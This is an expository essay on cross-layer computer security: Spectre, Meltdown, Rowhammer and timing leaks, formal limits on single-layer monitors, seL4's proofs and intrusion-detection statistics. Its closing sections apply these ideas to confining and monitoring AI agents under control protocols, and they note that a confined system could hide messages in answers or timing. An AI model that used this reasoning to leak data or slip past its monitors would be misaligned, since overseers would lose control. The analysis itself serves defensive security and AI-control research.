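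Meltdown and Spectre differ one layer down, in the processor's internal workings. A complete record of those workings during a Meltdown attack would show that a value from memory marked as off limits affected the cache, so the harm can be described at that layer alone. The same record of a Spectre attack would show a read, a wrong prediction and a second read, with both reads from memory that the program may use. The rule that the list ends at ten exists only in the program, so describing the harm takes terms from both layers. This makes Spectre a much clearer case of a cross-layer attack. This difference also helps explain why Meltdown was easier to fix.

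Rowhammer violates the guarantee that memory keeps its contents when a program reads it. A tester can catch a faulty chip by reading it often enough and comparing what it holds with what it should hold. The same comparison would never find Spectre, because the instruction set guarantees nothing about time or cache contents, although programmers had relied on it as if it did. Whether Meltdown violates a guarantee is more debatable, since a customer could reasonably take "off limits" to mean that the processor wouldn't use the data at all. Researchers have also published work that combines Rowhammer with Spectre in one attack.

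## Why secure layers do not add up to a secure system

Ruthenis claims that nobody can discover a cross-layer attack by reasoning about one layer at a time. This fits the noisy hard drive better than Rowhammer, because error correction within the memory layer can often detect Rowhammer's bit flips. Writing the claim as an argument with explicit premises lets readers check which attacks it covers.

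### The argument from views

Call a complete history of a system, from the application down to the circuits, a run, and write t for it. Someone who watches only layer i sees part of the run. Call this part the layer's view and write it as pᵢ(t). A database's view, for example, consists of the commands it receives and the contents of its tables. Now take a harmful run h and suppose that:

- each monitor watches one layer and decides from that layer's view alone whether to raise an alarm;
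- no monitor ever raises an alarm during a harmless run;
- for every layer i, some harmless run g has the same view as h, so that pᵢ(g) = pᵢ(h).

Then no monitor detects h. The monitor on layer i raises no alarm during g, and it receives the same information during h, so it raises no alarm during h either.

An attack can match a different harmless run at each layer. In a Spectre attack, the application receives a request for a position outside its list, as it would if a user mistyped. The processor mispredicts a branch and reads memory that the program is allowed to use, which also happens all the time in honest programs. The argument holds even if the typing mistake and the misprediction don't occur in the same harmless run.

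Whether the last premise is true depends on the attack. If a website's login page never deletes a table in any harmless run, a monitor on the database can catch an SQL injection that deletes one. The premise about false alarms is also strict. The argument holds even if a harmless run that looks like h occurs only once a century, but an owner who accepts one false alarm a century could then catch h from a single layer. So the argument rules out perfect single-layer monitors but not useful ones. How useful a monitor is depends on how often harmless runs look the same as the attack at its layer.

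In the worst case, harmless and harmful runs produce each single-layer view equally often. Suppose a system has two layers and the view of each is a single bit. The harmless runs are (0,1) and (1,0), the harmful ones are (0,0) and (1,1), and all four are equally frequent. A 0 at the first layer is equally likely to come from a harmless run or a harmful one, and so is a 1. A monitor that reads only that layer is therefore right half the time, whatever rule it follows. The same holds for the second layer. A monitor that reads both layers and raises an alarm when the bits match is always right.

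| Run | Harmful? | Layer 1 monitor (alarm on 0) | Layer 2 monitor (alarm on 1) | Joint monitor (alarm if bits match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | no | alarm | alarm | silent |
| (1,0) | no | silent | silent | silent |
| (0,0) | yes | alarm | silent | alarm |
| (1,1) | yes | silent | alarm | alarm |

An owner who uses both single-layer monitors in the table and responds to every alarm would catch both harmful runs, but would also respond to a false alarm in one of the two harmless runs. The owner would be right in three of the four runs, although each monitor is worthless alone. Because the owner's response depends on both layers, the owner is already acting as a crude joint monitor. If the owner allows no false alarms from either monitor, each has to stay silent on both 0 and 1, and together they catch nothing.

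If the first bit is a digit of a secret file and the second is whether the hard drive is noisy at that moment, the two will match about half the time by chance in a real harmless run. One match therefore doesn't show that the file is leaking, but the chance of 20 accidental matches in a row is about one in a million. A joint monitor would need a long record to detect the leak, and someone would have to think of comparing the file with the noise.

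Joint monitoring fails if a single harmless run g matches the harmful run h on every watched layer, because the combined view is then the same for both runs. For example, monitoring all the computer's layers together can't reveal whether anybody is listening to the noisy hard drive. The defender has to watch something else, such as the room, or make the harmful run impossible.

### Noninterference

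The argument so far treats every run as harmful or harmless in itself. This often doesn't work for leaks, because defining a leak requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the secret had been different. For example, if a drive is noisy at noon on Tuesday, whether the noise leaks the salary list depends on whether the drive would have been quiet with different salaries.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) used the idea of noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains it in terms of two domains, such as two groups of users. The first doesn't interfere with the second if none of its actions can influence what the second sees afterwards.

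Let w be a sequence of commands from both groups, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the first group's commands. Let O(w) be everything the second group sees when the system carries out w. A deterministic system satisfies noninterference if, for every w:

O(w) = O(purge(w)).

Suppose doctors at a clinic write confidential notes and a receptionist sees only the appointments. Noninterference requires the receptionist's screen to look the same as it would if the doctors had entered nothing. But if opening a patient's notes locks the appointment file, the receptionist gets a message that the file is in use. Lampson's file-lock channel violates noninterference in this way, although nobody reads anything without permission.

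If a program takes a secret s and a public input x, and O(s, x) is what an observer can see, the corresponding requirement is that O(s, x) = O(s′, x) for every x and every pair of secrets s and s′. Programmers have to show the same property under the hardware-software contracts for speculative processors.

Neither formula specifies what O contains, so whoever applies the definition has to choose, and that choice can determine whether a program passes.

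### A password check that stops early

*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) gives a textbook example of a program that checks a password by first comparing its length with that of the guess. It then compares the two letter by letter and returns "no" at the first letter that differs.

Strictly, even the answer violates noninterference, because changing the password can turn a "no" into a "yes". But a password check is useless unless it reveals whether the guess was right, so the policy has to permit this one leak, and we compare only passwords that give the same answer.

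Suppose somebody guesses BIRD, and the real password is either BIKE or WOLF. If O contains only the answer, the observer sees "no" in both cases and the program passes. If O also contains the program's running time, the program fails, because it compares three letters before rejecting the guess against BIKE but only one against WOLF.

An attacker who sees only whether each guess is right may have to try all 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lower-case letters. An attacker who can also time the answers accurately enough can work out one letter at a time. That takes at most 26 guesses per letter, or 208 in total, after a few more to find the length. Paykin and colleagues describe the number of guesses as linear in the length of the password.

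The programming language doesn't specify how long a password comparison takes. A proof in that language's terms that the program reveals only "yes" or "no" can therefore be correct even though the running time leaks the password. When people call a layer secure, they usually mean that it is secure against an attacker who sees only what that layer's terms can describe, but attackers can observe whatever their instruments detect.

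### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that watched the password check would see a guess, a few comparisons and a refusal. No single such run is wrong. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break the policy. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way.

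Such a monitor can observe only the steps the current run has taken so far, so it must evaluate each run without reference to other runs the program might have had. It can't allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will correct it, because the program might end first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They require that some bad event never happens, where the event is visible when it happens and nothing afterwards can undo it.

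Access control is a safety property, since the bad event is an attempt at a forbidden operation. A rule against sending messages after reading a file is also a safety property, as is a rule that no user may wait longer than a minute. A rule that no user may wait forever is not, because at any moment the wait might still end. Schneider found that information flow is not a safety property, or even a property of single runs, because whether information flows from x to y in one run depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs.

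A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy, so the theorem only limits how precisely it can do so. For example, a policy that forbids a program from sending anything after it reads a file stops it from sending the file's contents, but also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that the strictest policy forbids every run.

Schneider also showed that several of these monitors combined enforce all their policies at once, so an organisation can divide a complicated policy among them. But separate rules for separate layers can't express every policy. In the two-bit example, each layer's rule has to accept both 0 and 1, because rejecting either would stop a harmless run, so together the two rules accept all four runs.

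*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) later gave a general account of policies that depend on more than one run. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so whether a system satisfies it can depend on how the system's runs relate to each other. A limit on the average response time over all runs is a simple example, because faster responses in other runs can make up for a slow one.

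In another of their examples, a secret is split into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system is allowed to reveal some of the shares but never all k, even across runs. If each run reveals a different share, a monitor that resets between runs will accept every run, but someone who keeps the outputs will eventually have the whole secret.

Clarkson and Schneider found that all the information-flow policies they examined were hyperproperties, not properties of single runs. They believe information flow is tied to "correlations between (not within) executions", but they don't claim to have proved this in general, because "information-flow policy" has no universally accepted definition.

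Testing and proof are not subject to the same limit. Two runs are enough to refute some of these policies, as the runs with BIKE and WOLF show that the password check leaks information through its timing. A standard way to prove such a policy for a program P is to make a copy P′, rename all its variables, and treat P followed by P′ as one program. If the public variables of P and P′ start out equal, they must be equal at the end, whatever the secrets were. This is an ordinary property of single runs of the doubled program. Clarkson and Schneider proved that the same method, with k copies, works for any policy if every violation shows up in some set of at most k finite runs.

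A monitor on a live system can't do this unless it can rerun the system with a different secret. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys ways to specify, check and monitor requirements on sets of runs.

### Secure parts that form an insecure system

Engineers would like to check each part of a system separately and conclude that the whole is secure. This works for safety properties but not always for noninterference, as McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*.

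A small example uses two parts, A and B. Part A picks a random bit x and shows it to the secret side of the system, which replies with a bit y. A then publishes 0 if x and y are equal and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only the published bit learns nothing about y, because either result is possible for either value of y, depending on x. A therefore satisfies generalized noninterference, a version of noninterference for systems that make random choices. This property holds if any secret inputs are compatible with anything the public might see.

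Part B works only on the secret side and publishes nothing, so it satisfies the same requirement. It holds a secret bit s. When it receives x from A, it replies with x if s is 0 and with the opposite of x if s is 1. A then publishes the value of s, so the two parts together reveal the secret in every run.

The proof that A is secure covered any y, but not one that somebody had chosen after seeing x. That choice became possible only because A sends a bit to B and B sends one back, which is called feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback, and they also gave a way to preserve it when combining parts with feedback. Real systems contain a lot of feedback. For example, an operating system sends a command to a disk and decides what to do next based on the disk's reply.

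Some stronger requirements do survive when systems are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness and proves that connecting systems that satisfy it produces a system that also satisfies it. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) proposes a simpler one, separability, which requires any possible secret activity to be compatible with any possible public activity. Part A fails this requirement because x and y together determine the published bit. Separability survives feedback, but for most of the requirements McLean studied, whether they survive it depends on the particular system.

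So a designer who picks the right requirement at the start can check parts separately, but practical tools often enforce a different one. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that two programs can each satisfy the condition behind several of these tools, including Jif and the SPARK Examiner, and still form an insecure system when they run side by side. The condition does not rule out leaks that occur because a program stops making progress. If that program runs alone, its output just ends, but a second program running beside it can detect the silence and report it.

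### Secure designs that lose security in the details

The lower of two neighbouring layers usually carries out what the upper one describes, rather than exchanging messages with it as A and B do. Programmers often work in the same direction, starting from an abstract design and adding detail in steps until a computer can execute it. This is called refinement. Each step may narrow down what the system does but must not add behaviour that the design rules out, so the runs of the detailed version must be a subset of the runs of the design.

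Refinement preserves every property of single runs. If no run of a design opens a forbidden file, no run of its implementation does either, because the implementation's runs are a subset of the design's. But refinement can break security, a problem known as the refinement paradox. Clarkson and Schneider give a simple example. A design allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so an observer can't infer h from the output. A programmer then writes a version that always outputs h. This is a correct implementation, because the design allows every one of its runs, but it reveals the secret every time.

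An implementation can follow every rule of the design and still be insecure, because the design's security depended on possible runs that the programmer was free to remove. McLean distinguishes this from the danger that lower-level detail may introduce new channels. The cache in a Spectre attack is one such channel.

A designer can avoid the paradox by requiring that the system look deterministic to the public. Any two runs that start out looking the same to a public observer must then continue to look the same. The design above fails this test before anyone implements it, because its output varies. A system that passes will still pass after any of its runs are removed. However, the designer must settle every choice the public could notice, and abstract designs are meant partly to leave choices open. The test also doesn't help against new channels, because it covers only what the design defines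 as visible.

Two correct implementations of one design can also differ in how they respond to a hardware fault. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien designed a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets and releases each one to whoever submits its password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, and the server is secure if an attacker with n attempts has at most n chances in 2³² of getting somebody else's secret, which is no better than guessing. He wrote two versions for a toy computer. One searches a plain table from top to bottom. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each entry contains the address of the next.

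Dullien compared two versions of a very small program, one that stores its entries in a plain table and one that uses linked lists. He proved that an attacker who can flip one memory bit of their choice can't do better than guessing against the table version, but can against the linked lists. In the linked version, a flip can change an address, so the program treats the wrong part of memory as an entry. Nothing in the design gives a reason to prefer the table, and both versions give the same answers in normal operation. The result also shows that careful choices at a lower layer can make software withstand a fault like one caused by Rowhammer, at least in a program this small.

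### Secure compilation

Compilers do most refinement today, automatically translating a program into the terms of the layer below. A correct compiler preserves what the program does. Researchers in secure compilation also want to ensure that an attacker at the lower layer can do nothing to the compiled program that an attacker couldn't already do in the original language. For years their standard was full abstraction, which requires that if no code in the original language can distinguish two pieces of a program, no code at the lower layer can distinguish their compiled versions.

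Paykin and colleagues describe how Java fell short of this as recently as version 8. A programmer could make a value private to one class, a unit of a Java program, and a second class nested inside the first could still use it. The machine that runs compiled Java treated nested classes as separate classes, so the compiler added a hidden function that gave the nested class access to the value. Other Java programs couldn't call that function, but an attacker who wrote code directly for the lower layer could.

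Paykin and colleagues use this idea to define "weird machine" more exactly. Dullien had defined it by comparing a program with the machine its developer intended, which often exists only in the developer's head. They instead compare the program with the written rules of the original language. Let V be a piece of a program and V↓ its compiled form. Code A at the lower layer is an exploit of V if no code C in the original language, when combined with V, behaves as A does when combined with V↓. The weird machine of V is the set of behaviours its exploits produce. SQL injection fits this definition if the original language treats a user number as a number, because text can make the compiled program print the whole table of users and no number can make the original do so.

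They then prove that a compiler leaves no exploits if and only if it preserves every hyperproperty. This means that whatever V guarantees against all code in the original language, V↓ also guarantees against all code at the lower layer. Preserving only properties of single runs isn't enough. In the password check, any single run of a timing attack could also happen without a clock, if the attacker made very lucky guesses. But no code without a clock can find every possible password in a number of guesses proportional to the password's length, so the exploit appears only when we look at all the runs together.

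Real compilers work in many stages, and an exploit may arise in one of them. If the other stages are correct, and behaviours correspond in an orderly way from stage to stage, those stages preserve the exploit, and it becomes an exploit of the whole compiler. Other stages do sometimes remove an exploit, for example when a later mistake happens to cancel an earlier one.

What counts as an exploit under this definition depends on the original language. A program that stores its passwords unencrypted is insecure but may have no exploits by this definition, because code in the original language can read the passwords too. If the language assumes unlimited memory, anything that makes the compiled program run out of memory counts as an exploit. A proof of secure compilation therefore shows that the upper layer's guarantees still hold at the lower layer, but somebody still has to check that those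 are the guarantees the user needs.

### The proof for seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs. It can divide a computer into partitions and control which of them may send information to which. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's actual code, 8,830 lines of C, and checked the proof by computer. They assumed that all the software in the partitions is malicious and working together, and that the attacker knows everything except the contents of the other partitions.

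Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for an abstract specification much simpler than the C code, then carried the result over to the code. They could do this because an earlier project, which took about 25 person-years, had proved that the code refines the specification. They estimate that working this way, rather than reasoning about the code directly, saved about nine-tenths of the work. Because of the refinement paradox, the method is valid only for some forms of noninterference, so they chose one under which the specification can't leave open any choice whose outcome a user could observe.

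The specification failed this test at first. Programs could see several choices that the kernel made using internal data missing from the specification, and each was a possible channel. The team had to make the specification more detailed, which took 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

They also found a channel that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own permission could find out whether another partition still held one. They closed the channel by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of every such permission where no partition can reach it. Lampson had doubted that any rigorous method could find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. The proof comes close to doing so for channels that pass through stored data in a kernel of this size.

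The proof rests on several assumptions. Devices must not access memory directly, partitions must not communicate through external devices, and the compiler, the start-up code, 450 lines of assembly language and the hardware must all work correctly. Murray and Sewell (2013) later reported that the theorems now apply to the compiled kernel, so users no longer need to trust the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the whole chain of proofs, which includes an analysis of the kernel's longest possible response time.

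The proof does not cover fine-grained timing. The formal model of the machine has no caches whose speed a program could measure, and Murray and colleagues say that timing channels through shared caches and devices certainly exist in seL4. A partition can also delay the next one slightly by making a system call just before its turn ends. Remedies such as emptying the caches at every switch between partitions slow the system down, and how much protection is worth having depends on how the system is used.

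The attacks in the earlier sections fall outside the theorem for different reasons. A Rowhammer flip violates the assumption that the hardware works correctly, so the theorem doesn't apply on vulnerable memory. Spectre leaks information through timing, which the theorem doesn't cover. The model also leaves out the sounds and radio waves a computer gives off, and the intended setting is a physically secured machine. In 2013, five years before Spectre was disclosed, Murray and colleagues argued that nobody can fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that a system's owner can at best expect to limit how fast they leak.

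## Detecting and preventing attacks that cross layers

No proof covers everything a computer does, so owners also watch their systems for signs of attack or remove the paths an attack would need. Watching is easier to add to an existing system, but it can't distinguish an attack from harmless activity that looks the same on every watched layer. Even where the two differ, each sign may be weak.

### How weak signs combine

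Suppose attackers are active on a computer in one hour out of a million, and an unusual number of cache misses is five times as likely in such an hour as in any other. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, seeing the misses multiplies the odds of an attack by five, to one in 200,000. Four independent signs of this strength multiply the odds by 5⁴, or 625, to about one in 1,600, and it takes nine to make an attack more likely than not.

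Odds of one in 1,600 are too low to justify shutting down a server or accusing anyone, but they might justify a small step, such as keeping more detailed logs for an hour.

A monitor that alerts only when all four signs appear will also miss most attacks. Suppose each sign appears independently in half of the hours with an attack and a tenth of the others. All four then appear together in one attack hour out of 16 and one harmless hour out of 10,000. A firm with 1,000 such computers would have about nine attack hours a year. Every two years, the monitor would detect about one of them and raise roughly 1,750 false alarms.

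Multiplying the odds is valid only if the signs are independent, both during attacks and at other times. Signs from different layers often share an innocent cause. Compiling a large program, for example, heats the processor, moves the drive's arm and fills the cache. If two of the signs above were independent, they would appear together in 25 per cent of attack hours and 1 per cent of harmless ones, which multiplies the odds by 25. But if half of the harmless hours with one sign also have the other, the two appear together in 5 per cent of harmless hours and multiply the odds by only five, the same as a single sign.

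Dependence can also make signs more informative, as when a drive's noise keeps matching the digits of a secret file.

### Why most alarms are false

People tend to overlook how much an event's rarity affects what a positive test result means. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being sick, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

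He then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Let d be the share of those records that set off an alarm, and f the share of harmless records that do. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

0.00002d / (0.00002d + 0.99998f).

With a perfect detection rate (d = 1) and a false alarm rate (f) of one in 100,000, two thirds of alarms are genuine. Lowering d to 0.7 reduces this share only to 58 per cent, but raising f to one in 1,000 reduces it to 2 per cent, even if d is still perfect. So the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson expected security staff to learn quickly to ignore a monitor that was usually wrong. He doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 while still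 catching at least half of intrusions.

He assumed two intrusions a day, but successful attacks through caches or memory cells are surely much rarer. If there were one intrusion a year, a detector with a perfect detection rate and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would be right about once in 370 alarms.

### Hardware performance counters

Modern processors contain hardware performance counters, which count events such as cache misses and wrong branch predictions. Chip makers added them for debugging. Cache attacks cause unusual numbers of these events, so many researchers have proposed using the counters as a single-layer monitor for the microarchitecture. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) explains that this is attractive because an owner could leave high-overhead defences off until the counters suggest an attack.

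Some proposals report accuracies above 99 per cent, but a monitor that checks once a second and is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time would still raise 432 false alarms a day on a single computer.

Hardware performance counts are also unreliable. Das, Werner and colleagues (2019) found in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* that the same program can produce different counts each time it runs, because the operating system interrupts it and other programs share the processor. An Intel core can also count only seven of hundreds of kinds of event at once. Variations of 1 to 5 per cent can spoil a detector that relies on small differences, yet only four of the 41 security papers the researchers examined acknowledged the problem.

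Das and colleagues then tried to distinguish 313 samples of malicious software from everyday programs such as browsers and media players. A classifier scored 89 per cent on a measure that accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, and 87 per cent with a common way of collecting the data that lets in counts from other programs. In another experiment, they tested a defence against attacks that string together pieces of existing code. Detection fell from 19 per cent to zero when they read the counters more often, in part because each reading disturbs the counts. They concluded that the counters are "too fragile to be used as the sole source" of evidence in applications like these.

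Cache attacks should be easier to detect than ordinary malicious software, because they work through the very events that the counters record. However, Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found four weaknesses in many of the proposals for detecting them:

- they don't consider what their accuracy would mean in practice;
- they leave out part of the slowdown they cause;
- they detect attacks slowly, or don't report how long they take;
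- they assume an attacker who uses a published demonstration and doesn't try to hide it.

Meltdown could read about half a megabyte of memory per second, so a detector that takes even one second may be too late to save a key or a password. Kosasih and colleagues built a detector that performed about as well as the published ones, then showed that a cache attack can run without causing a statistically significant change in the processor's performance counters. They concluded that the method was not yet ready for real use. An owner could still use the counters as one weak sign of an attack among several, although a careful attacker may avoid changing them noticeably.

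### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records how information moves through a computer. Its nodes are running programs, files and network connections, and its edges are the interactions between them. For example, a mail program might save an attachment, the attachment starts a program, and the program reads the salary list and a week later connects to an unknown address. Each event is routine, but the graph links them into a chain, so it is well suited to detecting attacks spread over time or between programs. Most current detectors learn what a system's graph normally looks like and flag deviations.

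Many papers report nearly perfect results, mostly on attacks staged for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, still consider the detectors "nowhere near ready for real-world use". They and their colleagues checked the attack data by hand and found 41 to 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work had labelled thousands. A detector can score well against the earlier labels while giving an analyst tens of thousands of items to check.

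*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. On one dataset, the detector ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms, with a reported precision (the share of detections that are correct) of 94 per cent. Its scoring method gives credit for attack nodes within two steps of an alarm. Only seven of the alarms were on ThreaTrace's own list of malicious nodes, so the precision of the alarms themselves was 0.7 per cent. Moon and colleagues also found that the released code of four detectors used the test data's labels to choose a model or threshold, but nobody would have those labels before a real attack. For two of these detectors, on two datasets, removing this advantage cut the average score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

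A simple rule can compete with the learned detectors. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared four of them with an allowlist, which flags any program whose name or location didn't appear during training. At thresholds fixed before the test, the allowlist had the best balance between missed attack processes and false alarms on all four main datasets. On the dataset with the richest descriptions of programs and files, their own model scored 0.62 to the allowlist's 0.27 after they lowered the model's threshold. But they chose that threshold using the test results, so a real operator might not have chosen it.

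Guerra and colleagues also distinguish raising an alarm from explaining an attack. On one dataset, 88 per cent of what the Velox detector flagged was part of an attack, but it found fewer than 1 per cent of the attack's processes. That may be enough to start an investigation, but the analyst has to do the rest by hand.

Detectors do worse on real company data. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested five detectors on data from two security services, with about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. They measured how often a detector gives a malicious item a higher score than a harmless one; random guessing would give 50 per cent. The average was 61 per cent for a real attack that hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency and 57 per cent for one that stole information. When normal activity changed often, three detectors flagged more than 23 per cent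 of harmless items, even with no attack under way. A correction reduced the rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent, still about 10,000 times the rate in Axelsson's example.

Provenance graphs also cover a limited range of layers. They connect many programs over long periods, but they mostly record operating-system objects such as files and network connections. A Spectre attack's mispredicted reads involve neither, so they don't appear in the graph. *ProvICS* (2026) comes closer to a joint monitor by combining a provenance graph with network traffic and measurements of the physical process in an industrial control system, because attacks on such systems appear in all three at once.

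### The KLAYswap routing attack

On 3 February 2022, attackers stole about $2 million in cryptocurrency through KLAYswap, a Korean exchange. Princeton CITP describes how the attack moved up through three layers. The attackers first diverted internet traffic meant for another network, which let them obtain a certificate for a website that wasn't theirs. They then sent KLAYswap's customers altered code over a properly encrypted connection, and the code made the customers unknowingly transfer their money to the attackers.

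Certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, usually check an applicant by contacting the website over the network. In this attack, they reached the attackers instead, who passed the check. The customers' browsers then received a valid certificate and accepted it, since the change looked like an ordinary move to a new host.

Each layer can stop part of such an attack using the information available to it. The table shows one measure per layer that was already in use when the Princeton researchers wrote.

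| Layer | Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | A signed database of which network holds which addresses | False claims to own addresses, which can divert traffic worldwide | Some diversions that affect part of the internet |
| Certificates | Contacting the website from several places around the world | Diversions that affect part of the internet | Diversions that affect all of it |
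| Web application | Comparing outside code with a stored fingerprint, or hosting it locally | Attacks through the other sites a page loads code from | Diversion of the website's own traffic |

The attacks that get past the routing database tend to be local, and checks from several places are best at catching those. However, the checks are useful only if they are at least partly independent. If an attacker diverts traffic everywhere, all the checks return the same wrong result, so adding more of them doesn't help.

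None of these protections needs data from another layer, so they are easier to introduce than a joint monitor. But people at each layer have to act, and the Princeton researchers found that these people often dismiss such attacks as another layer's problem. Stronger remedies exist at every layer. For example, a routing protocol called BGPsec would prevent nearly all diversions, but it requires computationally intensive cryptography for every change of route, and routers at the time didn't support it.

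Misplaced trust between layers is also a problem with the error messages that routers send to report, for example, that a computer is unreachable. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Problem Statement for Cross-Layer Vulnerabilities due to Forged ICMP Errors*, explain that software often accepts such a message if it has the right format, although anyone could have forged it. They advise designers not to trust data merely because it comes from the layer below.

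### Removing the path

An owner who removes the path an attack uses doesn't have to recognise the attack, but each measure removes only some paths.

**Distance and shielding** work against attacks that use sound, heat or radio. Moving two machines slightly apart is enough to stop heat attacks, but stopping radio attacks may require optical cables, a large guarded area around the machine, or both. *Side-channels*, a post on an online forum, calls distance the best defence but points out that timing information travels as far as a computer's answers do, so somebody on another continent can still time a password check.

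**Dedicated hardware** means that customers who don't trust each other never share a machine. One customer's programs then can't observe another's cache or flip bits in another's memory. However, this leaves equipment idle. If each customer needs only a fifth of a computer, giving everyone a whole one takes five times as many computers as sharing would. Dedicated hardware also doesn't protect against untrusted code that the customer brings in, such as the scripts in a web page.

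**Partitioning** lets programs share a machine while keeping their use of it separate. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes a method called time protection, which researchers have tried out in seL4. The operating system gives each group of programs its own part of the large shared caches. The small caches and predictors inside a processor core are harder to divide, so the system empties them whenever it switches groups. The time this takes can vary with what the previous group did, which would itself leak information, so the system always waits for the longest time the operation could take.

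Each group can't use cache space that belongs to the others, even when the others don't need it. The waiting and emptying also take time, although researchers who added support to an open-source processor core report no loss of performance and little extra complexity. The paper also expresses the method in a mathematical form that can be linked to seL4's existing proofs, which don't cover timing. The method needs hardware that can reset or divide everything the groups share, and it doesn't stop programs within a group from spying on each other.

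**Redundancy** protects against faults. If each of three computers has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a particular wrong answer, at least two will give it about three times in a million. When only one does, a majority vote corrects it. This takes three times the equipment and a reliable way to count the votes. The calculation assumes that the computers fail independently, so it doesn't hold if all three run the same faulty program or an attacker can reach all of them in the same way. Redundancy also makes leaks somewhat more likely, because three machines hold any secret data instead of one.

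**Refusing to run untrusted code** removes the starting point of most attacks on caches, predictors and memory cells. It suits a pump controller but not a phone or a cloud server, and if the program can't be changed at all, fixing a bug means replacing the chip. Attackers can also do harm with data alone, as in a buffer overflow, and an eavesdropper doesn't need to run any code.

### Why leaking in is easier to stop than leaking out

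Lampson wanted to stop a confined program from leaking its customer's data. *Side-channels* argues that the flow of information into a program is much easier to control, and that a program can be kept from learning about the world around it.

Someone outside a computer can observe it with an accurate clock, a microphone or a probe on the memory wires, but a program inside has only what the machine gives it. If the program correctly computes a function f of an input x, with no other source of variation, then its result is f(x) and every intermediate step is also determined by x, whatever happens outside. The program therefore cannot distinguish between two outside worlds that supply the same x. This is noninterference, with the outside world as the secret and the program as the observer.

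To achieve this, the operator has to withhold clocks, network access and random numbers from the program. Random numbers matter because computers often obtain them from physical noise, which is information from outside. The memory should correct its own errors, and parts of the program that run in parallel must exchange data in a fixed order. Blockchain networks already run programs this way because many computers must reach the same result.

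The input must not reveal the information either. The post's example of a safe input for an AI system is the game of Go, which the system can learn by playing against itself. A system that learns from web pages will find out about people and biology, whatever the operator does about clocks.

One reader objected that Spectre lets a confined script read data it was never given. The post's author replied that the script needs a clock or something that can act as one. Making the clock less precise doesn't stop the attack, as the Google engineers found with V8, so the operator has to remove every such clock. That is hard in a large parallel system because any part that runs at its own pace can act as a clock for the others. Synchronizing the parts prevents this but makes some of them wait.

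Another reader pointed out that even a perfectly repeatable program can obtain information about its machine. Computers round off long fractions, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order may reflect how many processor cores shared the work. This means that f includes the machine's way of doing arithmetic, which reveals a little about the people who built it, but it doesn't refute the argument.

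The strongest objections concern hardware errors, since the argument assumes that the machine computes f correctly. The post cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion hours of operation per device, and estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours. At those rates, the run would have at most a 6 per cent chance of a single fault, and a run a hundred times as long would average at most six. Random faults like these give a program almost no information. But these rates cover only accidental faults. The argument also depends on how well the memory resists Rowhammer, in which a program's own memory use can cause far more faults, in places that depend on the particular chip.

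The restrictions also make a program much less useful, because it can't look anything up, respond to events or use tools that do. It can still leak information by hiding a message in its answer or by varying how long it takes to answer.

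## What the cases imply for monitoring AI agents

A firm that lets an AI agent run code on its computers is in much the same position as Lampson's customer, who gave private data to someone else's tax calculator. The agent needs the firm's data to do its work, and the firm wants to be sure it does nothing else with that data. One approach is to train the agent to behave well. Another is to use an AI control protocol, a set of rules meant to keep an agent safe even if it is untrustworthy. The rules might list the files the agent may open, require a person's approval for some actions, and specify what happens when a monitor raises an alarm.

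The monitor can be an ordinary program or a second AI model, and it may read several records of the same work. Suppose an agent has to fix a website that shows dates in the wrong order.

| View | What it would contain here |
|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | A note that the server uses American dates, so the page template needs changing |
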